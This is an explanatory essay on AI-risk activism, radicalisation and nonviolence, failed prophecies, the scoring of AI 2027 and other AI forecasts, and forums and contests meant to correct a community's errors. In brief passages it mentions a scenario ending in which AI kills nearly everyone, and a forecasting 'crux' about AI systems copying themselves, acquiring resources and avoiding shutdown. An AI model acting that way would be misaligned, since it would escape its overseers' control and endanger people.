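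Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames apocalyptic rhetoric, which she told Goldman can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. Techdirt similarly argues, in Kirchner's case, that the social dynamics of "AI Doomerism" turn abstract fears into real threats. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, considers it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He thinks resentment comes from ignoring people's concerns, as it did among the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century.

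Weiss-Blatt's warning is plausible for a few vulnerable people, but a great many others have heard the same predictions and harmed nobody. There is also no obvious remedy, because campaigners who expect extinction cannot honestly call the danger small. They can still avoid suggesting that particular people deserve to suffer for it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with its new director of public engagement, the podcaster John Sherman, after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

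Much of the anger at AI companies in 2026 had causes other than fear of extinction. A Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, links the backlash to mass layoffs and the spread of data centres, among other grievances. In August police arrested 13 student activists who had held a peaceful sit-in in the lobby of a Washington building where OpenAI has an office. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, quotes an organiser who spoke of jobs, drinking water and bought elections, and did not mention extinction. A person with the same grievances could also send a threat, so a threat against an AI company is weak evidence about the safety movement unless there is evidence of the motive.

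### What very high stakes permit

Some campaigners think they are obliged to escalate when milder tactics fail. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes researchers and campaigners who sound the alarm, meet indifference, and turn to demonstrations and finally to direct action such as sit-ins and blockades. The post argues for civil disobedience, but a reader could use the same reasoning to justify more serious crimes, since almost any crime seems minor compared with everyone dying.

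A little arithmetic shows where that reasoning goes wrong. Let *N* be the number of lives at stake, *u* the chance that an act prevents the catastrophe, *d* the chance that it causes one that would not otherwise have happened, and *h* the number of people the act itself kills. The average number of lives saved is

*N* × (*u* − *d*) − *h*.

With eight billion lives at stake, an act with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction saves 8,000 lives on average if it has no chance of causing extinction. If it also has a two-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, it loses 8,000 lives on average. Higher stakes multiply the good and the harm equally, so they cannot show that a drastic act is better than a mild one. That depends on whether the act is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it, and nobody can estimate such tiny chances well enough to tell. An attack could discredit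 the people asking for regulation or make companies more secretive, and either could raise the risk. Most people also believe that murder is wrong whatever the result of the calculation, which protects them from errors in it.

Large movements face a further problem, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If many people can each act alone, the one who most overrates the benefits decides for everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people read a forum, and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding that violence is justified and acting on it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. One reader may therefore carry out an attack even if almost all the others show restraint.

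### Whether the remaining members harden

According to one theory of radicalisation, moderates leave a group or expel the extremists, after which each faction hears fewer objections and becomes more extreme. The first split partly fits this theory, because PauseAI removed the people who wanted to break the law and they formed a group in which everyone accepted lawbreaking.

The next split came when Kirchner allegedly turned to violence, and this time the group opposed escalation. A member refused him money, and the group reported him and publicly reaffirmed nonviolence. Members who were willing to go to jail for chaining a door still saw an attack on people as a betrayal. If anyone became more extreme, it seems to have been Kirchner alone, who then had no colleagues to restrain him.

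In *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013), the sociologist Donatella della Porta compared underground groups from several countries and ideologies. She found that violence grew through escalating clashes with police and competition among militant factions, and that groups became more extreme once secrecy cut them off from the wider movement. Stop AI has worked openly, with a public forum and members who defend their actions in court. It resembles the groups in her study much less than the Zizians do.

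### How radicals affect moderates

Sociologists have studied whether a movement's militant wing, which they call its radical flank, helps or harms the moderates. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose as Black activism became more militant in the 1960s. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics produced this effect, but radical aims did not.

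Real protests have given similar results. Social Change Lab researchers and Simpson surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Waging Nonviolence (2025), which urges AI campaigners to build a mass movement, credits Extinction Rebellion's disruption of London in 2019 with getting Parliament to speak of a "climate emergency". The timing is suggestive, but school strikes and scientists' warnings were also putting pressure on Parliament in those months.

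Armed violence seems more likely to hurt a protest movement than help it. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or win independence. Campaigns were no more likely to succeed when an armed struggle took place at the same time, and the armed struggle was associated with lower public participation, which reduced their chances. The comparison with AI protest groups is loose because these campaigns had far larger aims than AI regulation.

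PauseAI may gain less from a radical flank than the experiments suggest. Participants in those studies read about two groups they could easily tell apart, whereas the public has to distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore was answering reporters' questions while trying to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she complained of being "smeared". Weiss-Blatt also fears that lawbreaking by one group makes violence by someone else more likely, which the flank studies do not measure.

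### How the groups try to prevent violence

PauseAI explicitly prohibits violence, and Elmore says it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages. Stop AI bans talk of violence on its forum and reported one of its own founders. Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin, who studied British animal rights, far-right and jihadist activists, call such restraints "internal brakes". Members tell one another that violence would be wrong, would backfire or is not what people like them do. The researchers catalogued these brakes but did not measure how well they work.

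Stop AI's two cases show what its safeguards can and cannot do. Hall worked with Kirchner, so he could refuse him money and recognise the danger. The forum's rule worked as intended with Moreno-Gama, but once he went silent, nobody there knew what he was thinking. A moderator who responded to a question like his with a private conversation might learn more than one who only stated the rule. However, most people who ask such questions are probably harmless, and volunteers are not trained to identify the others.

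Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt takes the opposite view, that activism draws people towards violence. Both could be true of different people, and there are too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

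On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Callender wants the company to give up recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He also wants it to put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he has set eight conditions and would stop if Anthropic or anyone else met one of them. Several people joined him in skipping a meal at Thanksgiving.

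Reichstadter had tried the same tactic there in 2025. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that he took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, and that the protest got press coverage but no response from Anthropic. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion among effective altruists, one commenter argued that such a strike mainly impresses people who already agree, shows loyalty to other radicals and encourages them to harm themselves too. On this view, the strike is a costly signal, much like the sacrifices communes asked of their members. Another commenter thought effective altruists were too quick to call hunger strikes useless. Some rationalists would presume that anyone who decides to risk their life for the cause has miscalculated.

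On 2 December, Callender's tenth day without food, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. The advocates may still be sincere, because someone can expect a catastrophe and still judge that a blockade would not prevent it, or believe that some acts are wrong however much is at stake.

Friendship may also explain some of the restraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complains that a November demonstration on the day Anthropic listed its shares was far too friendly to the company. Some signs carried inside jokes, and another reminded Anthropic that it had said it would not push the frontier. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought a reporter would see a "family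 squabble". If Tadepalli is right, the community's insularity made the protest gentler and perhaps less clear to the public. The Wall Street Journal reports that young people are now leaving careers to join the campaign against AI. Newcomers without friends at the companies will have one less reason to hold back, so the groups' rules on violence matter more.

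## Dated predictions and what happens when they miss

Much of the urgency behind the protests and the AI companies' haste comes from a belief that decisive events are only a few years away. Some people in these communities have published dates, so their forecasts can be publicly proven wrong. Newly unsealed papers have cast serious doubt on the common assumption that believers become more fervent when a prediction fails. That assumption comes largely from one book about a flying-saucer group.

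### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space wrote messages through her hand. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

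*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that followers gathered at Martin's house and waited while one rescue time after another passed. Early on 21 December, Martin received a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity now contacted newspapers and looked for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with the facts. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by persuading others, because a belief seems more credible when more people share it.

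The psychologists expected this response only under five conditions. The believers had to hold the belief deeply, have acted on it in ways that were hard to undo, and have other believers around them. The belief had to be specific enough for events to refute, and the believers had to recognise that events had refuted it.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's papers and magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. In April 1954 Martin recorded messages from space telling her to gather followers. Charles Laughead, a university doctor who became one of her two most important followers, published her prophecy in a magazine that September and announced a book of her teachings. On 18 December Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".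 The psychologists also classified similar events differently depending on when they happened. When Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideas to a man selling cemetery plots in early December, they counted it as part of a quiet period, but when she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half later that month, they counted it as recruiting.

The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. When no saucer came, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling to keep his faith. Laughead replied at length that he had "given up just about everything" and could not afford to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another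 observer invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from space. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, so they supplied much of the social support the theory required.

The group soon dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a spacecraft to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. She later taught in California and the Southwest as Sister Thedra. Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled.

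Kelly calls this recanting, which is a little too strong. Martin and Laughead kept their belief in messages from space, and both seem to have adjusted the prophecy as much as they gave it up. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs deepened. Kelly also says the psychologists knew their central claims were false. Their notes show that they interfered and recorded evidence against their account, but it is harder to tell from the notes what they believed when they wrote the book.

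### How often groups survive a failed prophecy

Later researchers mostly failed to find the burst of recruiting that Festinger had described. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group in 1962 whose predicted disaster did not happen, and saw no such burst. Robert Balch and colleagues reported in 1983 that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruiting suffered after predicted dates passed.

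Scholars of new religious movements still believed that groups usually survive failed prophecies. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that a prophecy is only one part of a group's life, alongside its wider beliefs, rituals and friendships, and that "times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He pointed out that Festinger and his co-authors had written off the Millerites, who expected Christ's return in 1844 and whose successors now number in the millions.

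Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that this literature suffers from survivorship bias. Scholars can study the members and archives of a church that survives its failed prophecy, but a group that breaks up within two weeks may leave nothing to study. He found that even in the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ended. He reports that of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Groups fared better if they had based the prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they had relied on a leader's private revelations. The Millerites fit this pattern, since William Miller calculated his date from scripture.

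None of this refutes cognitive dissonance as a theory of individual psychology. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), which the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote, cites thousands of experiments and notes that the theory never predicted that believers would always become more convinced, or stay that way. In one study, Christians who accepted an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God then reported a stronger belief that he was. But that experiment measured what individuals said, so it cannot show that a group will hold together or win converts.

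A community whose dated prediction about AI fails is therefore more likely to lose members than the popular story implies. It might still survive, because AI forecasters argue from published trends that outsiders also accept, much as Miller argued from the Bible, which his neighbours already believed. Its survival would be weak evidence about whether its members were deluded.

### What is left of evaporative cooling

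Yudkowsky brought the old account into the rationalist community in a 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". In physics, letting the fastest atoms escape from a trap leaves the rest colder on average. He argued that the most sceptical members similarly leave first when a prophecy fails, and the group loses the people who had restrained the others. One of his examples was a follower of Martin who walked out when no saucer landed. He concluded that groups should tolerate their dissenters.

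Part of the argument is arithmetic and does not depend on Martin's group. Suppose six members are 90 per cent sure of a prophecy and four are 50 per cent sure, so that the average is 74 per cent. The prophecy fails, everyone becomes ten percentage points less sure, and the four doubters leave. The remaining six average 80 per cent, so the group would look more convinced to an observer even though every member had become less sure.

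There is also some evidence that doubters leave first. *When Prophecy Fails* describes several people who drifted away before the final deadline, including a woman who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. The essay's stronger claim is that those who remain become more extreme. Martin's group is a poor example of this, because those who remained soon dispersed too. In Balch's study, the group's size and conviction fell together, whereas the essay's claim implies that conviction should rise as doubters leave.

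Better support comes from experiments on group discussion. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who already liked Charles de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him with one another, and other researchers have found similar shifts. A group that has lost its doubters will have more discussions among people who already agree. But the effect is only a tendency. Stop AI, for example, reaffirmed nonviolence after its own split. Evaporative cooling remains a reasonable hypothesis about communities concerned with AI. To test it, researchers would have to record members' opinions before and after a group of them leaves.

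### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, founded the AI Futures Project after leaving the company. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that became one of the best-known dated forecasts about AI. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

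People took the scenario seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the 2021 post reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The record is impressive, but survivorship bias applies here too, because hardly anyone goes back to the 2021 forecasts that failed.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he and his colleagues thought it worth working out specific possibilities in detail. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. It is therefore fairer to score AI 2027's claims separately, and the dates for many of them have now passed.

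| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18bn a year in 2025 | About $20bn, at OpenAI |
| A leading company is worth $500bn by June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October 2025 |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months among American companies |
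| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Chinese models are about six months behind the best American one | About seven months |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The project could have used the more flattering average of all its individual predictions, 75 per cent, but nearly half of those concerned computing power, which it considered less important than what AI could do. It also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of coding tasks AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a correct curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve readers had seen.

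The authors also moved their expected dates later during 2025. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again shortened the estimates slightly and put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

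The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The post also warns that it was written quickly and may contain modelling errors.

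Some of their other changes deserve more suspicion. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, earlier years 10 per cent in total, and spreads the other 70 per cent thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but AI will probably arrive after it. Lifland has since said that his median at the time was 2030. But they called the scenario *AI 2027* and presented it as a "best guess", so they should have expected readers to remember the year.

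In August 2026 the AI Futures Project dropped some old predictions from its grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. This probably raised the result, because AI had gained only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The project announced the change and published its spreadsheet, so critics can add the dropped predictions back.

### Forecasts from other camps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2027, and urged the United States to get there before China. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade. This matters for his argument because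 a country cannot easily keep a lead in technology that anyone can download.

Companies' forecasts are often harder to score. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines the phrase so that the prediction can be tested and puts the chance of it coming true at around 6 per cent. Effective accelerationism's founders claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that use more energy, which is even harder to score because it has no date.

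The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it rates 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. People who follow AI for a living were therefore wrong about a third of the time when predicting only a year ahead.

Sceptics have missed too, generally by expecting too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, had underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective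 altruism, and had argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, so the finding favours a view he already held. But he also reports that his own numbers were too low.

Since both sides have missed, a missed date by itself is poor evidence of delusion. How much it should count depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening by a certain date and another gives it 6 per cent. If it happens, the result favours the first by 60 to 6, or ten to one. If it does not, the result favours the second by 94 to 40, or only about 2.4 to one. It would take several such misses to create a serious problem for the first forecaster.

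### Revising a forecast or explaining it away

People's behavior after a miss is more informative. In England in the 1960s, Richard Grave said that a Christlike figure called Truth had promised to reveal himself to the universe by Christmas morning 1967, "through the medium of nuclear evolution". Melton writes that groups around the world, known as the Universal Link, expected an event that everyone would see. When nothing happened, a member in Michigan wrote that people had missed the inner meaning of the words. A year later she reported "ample evidence" of a great outpouring of spiritual energy. In this process, which Melton calls spiritualization, believers replace a visible event with an invisible one that nobody can disprove.

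The AI Futures Project's grading of its own predictions is a good example of the alternative. The project compared its predictions with the actual figures, estimated how far the world was behind its scenario, and revised its expected dates accordingly.

An outsider should be able to tell whether a predicted event has happened. People could check, at least roughly, whether an AI company would rather lose its engineers than its coding models, but nobody can check whether an outpouring of spiritual energy has occurred.

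The original prediction should also remain available to readers. *AI 2027* is still online, with a dated note added. Martin's later followers, by contrast, wrote that they had "very little understanding" of what had happened to her between 1950 and 1955.

A failed prediction should count against the forecaster. Followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who died in 1814 without bearing the divine child she had promised, came to believe that the child had gone straight to heaven. One of them predicted his return in 1820. When that failed too, a rival won people over by arguing that the return would follow an indefinite period of testing, so the movement gave up only the date.

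It helps if forecasters say beforehand what would change their minds. The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

A predicted date that keeps receding is a less reliable sign of dishonesty than it seems. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a milestone in any given year will always have a median forecast about 6.6 years away, so the date will slip by a year every year. It is better to track the probability they give for a fixed date. At the start of 2026, this person should give a 41 per cent chance of the milestone being reached by the end of 2030, and after one uneventful year, 34 per cent. Revisions in both directions, like those of the AI Futures Project, are also mildly reassuring, because a forecaster who only moves one way is probably ignoring something.

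In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) traces the several ways the Watch Tower Society, which leads the Jehovah's Witnesses, calculated the last days over the years. He argues that the Society does not see prophecy as a prediction that can fail, so outsiders who score it are applying a standard its members never accepted. Most AI forecasters accept that their predictions can fail, so it is fair to score them.

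The AI Futures Project's hardest change to check came in August 2026, when it made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The project said it had previously been unclear about this. The condition makes sense when governments and companies are openly discussing limits, but it could also excuse almost any miss, since someone will always have slowed some part of development. The project could prevent this by stating now which laws, pauses or delays would count as a slowdown, and how many months each would move the forecast.

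Even if all these predictions came true, they would not settle the main dispute, which is about how dangerous AI is. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone. It could be right about revenue and coding but wrong about that outcome. People who underestimated the speed of progress could likewise be right that the danger is small. The forecasters expect to know by the end of 2027 whether AI can replace human researchers. If it cannot, and nobody has slowed development, they will have missed a date they confirmed only a year earlier, and their response will be a much harder test of their honesty than any so far.

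## Institutions built to catch the community's errors

Some forecasters grade their own predictions to catch mistakes. Effective altruists, rationalists and AI companies have also tried tournaments, prizes for critics, weighted voting, complaints panels and outside inspectors. A few of these have changed a decision, but others have mostly produced more discussion.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and later work, the American philosopher Helen Longino described what a scientific community needs to correct itself. Researchers interpret evidence through background assumptions. They rarely notice the ones everyone around them shares, but people who start from different assumptions are more likely to. Longino therefore proposed four conditions. The community needs recognised venues for criticism. Its members must respond to criticism and change their beliefs when the criticism is good.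 They need public standards that critics can appeal to. They must also treat everyone as capable of contributing, though they may give more weight to proven expertise. Longino called this "tempered equality" of intellectual authority.

The rationalist and effective altruist forums easily meet Longino's condition that critics have venues. How well the communities respond to criticism is harder to judge, and ConcernedEAs complained in their essay that members praised criticism more readily than they acted on it. Longino's conditions also don't specify when a community has answered a critic often enough to stop, and a community could meet all four and still be wrong. It therefore makes sense to judge each institution by what it has changed as well as by its design.

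### How much researchers should share

In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a mathematical model to show that a group can sometimes share its results too widely. Researchers in the model choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher runs some trials of whichever method currently seems better, sees the results of their neighbours in a network, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

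Suppose the new method is better but its first results are poor by chance. If everyone sees every result, they may all give up on it, and nobody will collect the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. If each researcher instead hears from only two neighbours in a ring, the poor results spread slowly, and somebody may still be testing the new method when better results come in. Zollman found that sparse networks reached the right answer more often than fully connected ones, though they took longer.

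His example from medicine was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach biopsies, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the model with a wider range of numbers in 2017. They found that less communication helps only when learning is difficult, either because there are few researchers, because each runs few trials, or because the two methods are almost equally good. If the old method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, the new method will score below 50 per cent in nearly half of all experiments with 1,000 trials. If the new method succeeds 55 per cent of the time, that will happen in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments, so sharing the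 results immediately does no harm.

Research on how to control very capable AI is probably one of the difficult cases, because nobody can yet run the decisive experiment. That is some reason to pursue several approaches, but little reason for secrecy. The researchers in Zollman's model always share results with somebody, whereas MIRI showed its private work to almost nobody outside and Leverage's teams hid theirs from one another. Zollman also found that stubborn researchers can preserve an idea even in a well-connected group, but that a group both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree. A funder could preserve variety without secrecy by deliberately supporting an unpopular approach.

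### Tournaments between people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments.

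Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction in 2100, so the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers to such questions. This encourages people to take opposing opinions seriously, but it also rewards guessing the consensus, a task that effective altruists in the AE Studio survey did badly.

Few superforecasters or AI experts changed their minds during months of argument with money at stake. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

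The institute scored the questions that had come due by 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who were more accurate about the near term were not noticeably more or less afraid of extinction, so the scores do little to settle the main dispute.

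In 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for the source of their disagreement. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, so the worried group's was still more than 160 times as high.

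The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. The groups mostly agreed about the next few years but differed about what would happen later, how quickly the world changes, and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

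This is evidence against the theory that insularity explains beliefs about AI risk. People from both camps spent two months reading each other's best arguments and barely changed their views, so a lack of contact cannot have been the main cause of their disagreement. But only 22 people took part, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Prolonged contact might have more effect on newcomers, who have not yet built a career or reputation on an answer.

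The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began publishing results in 2025. It collects monthly forecasts over three years from more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In early rounds, the experts expected large effects from AI but slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies predicted. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see who changes their mind after an unexpected result.

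### Prizes for critics

In 2022 organisers within effective altruism held a contest for criticism of the movement. They received 341 entries, including the unheeded warning about cryptocurrency billionaires, and gave about $120,000 to 31 winners. Several of the most successful entries examined models that funders used, such as GiveWell's estimates of what each charity achieves and a prominent forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

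The clearest case of criticism changing a view of where money should go came slightly earlier. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on well-being, examined GiveWell's case for treating children for intestinal worms. GiveWell had assumed that the treatment's effect on earnings would stay constant throughout the children's working lives, but the data suggested that it faded. GiveWell replied that the criticism was right, and that it would have recommended between $2 million and $8 million less for deworming if it had known. It later paid the critics a prize and opened a Change Our Mind contest to attract similar work.

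Funding decisions about AI risk are much harder for critics to check than GiveWell's estimates. GiveWell publishes a spreadsheet, so a critic can alter one number and show how the estimate changes. A funder's belief that one kind of safety research is more promising than another usually rests on a judgement that contains no number to alter.

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund made it harder for itself to praise critics and then carry on as before. It published its own probability estimates and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who changed them by a stated amount. For example, it put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, once artificial general intelligence existed, at 15 per cent, and offered the top prize for an argument that moved this estimate below 3 per cent or above 75. FTX collapsed two months later, before anyone could see whether the fund would pay.

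Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six entries. One of the top prizes went to three economists, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish. They reasoned that people who expect either extinction or enormous wealth soon have less reason to save, which should push up interest rates. Long-term rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. Several other winners argued that catastrophe was less likely than many people in AI safety believed, so the judges were willing to reward disagreement. But Open Philanthropy did not announce any change to its grants in response, and its spending on AI safety kept growing. It may have had good reasons, since AI has advanced much faster than investors seemed to expect.

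### Referees and forum votes

Academic journals and conferences ask a few specialists to judge a paper before publication, often without telling them who wrote it. On forums such as LessWrong, readers judge posts after publication. Brennan credits rationalists with reaching correct views about COVID-19 while many others were still saying that masks did not work. Journal review could hardly have been as fast.

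A vote on a LessWrong post is also a judgement about its author, because members earn "karma" when others vote for what they write. The more karma members have, the more their own votes count. On the scale the site has used for years, a strong vote is worth one point from a new member, six from a member with 1,000 karma, and ten from a member with 25,000. One member with 25,000 karma can therefore cancel out the strong votes of ten new members who find a post convincing.

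Longino would allow a community to give more weight to expertise, but karma measures how much existing members have liked a person's writing. Someone whose posts fit the community's assumptions gains influence over which posts do well next, while a knowledgeable critic from outside starts with almost none. The system also makes the forum harder to flood with spam or organised voting.

Early votes can also mislead. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a single positive vote to randomly chosen new comments on a news site. Those comments ended up with scores about 25 per cent higher on average, because later readers followed the first vote. An early vote from a respected member might have a larger effect on a site with weighted votes, such as LessWrong, but nobody has run the experiment there.

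The people who run LessWrong have tried to reduce these problems. Since 2022 readers have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, so they can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. Every year members also reassess posts from an earlier year, after the excitement has faded and some of the claims have been tested. Critics outside the community rarely take part in the voting or the review.

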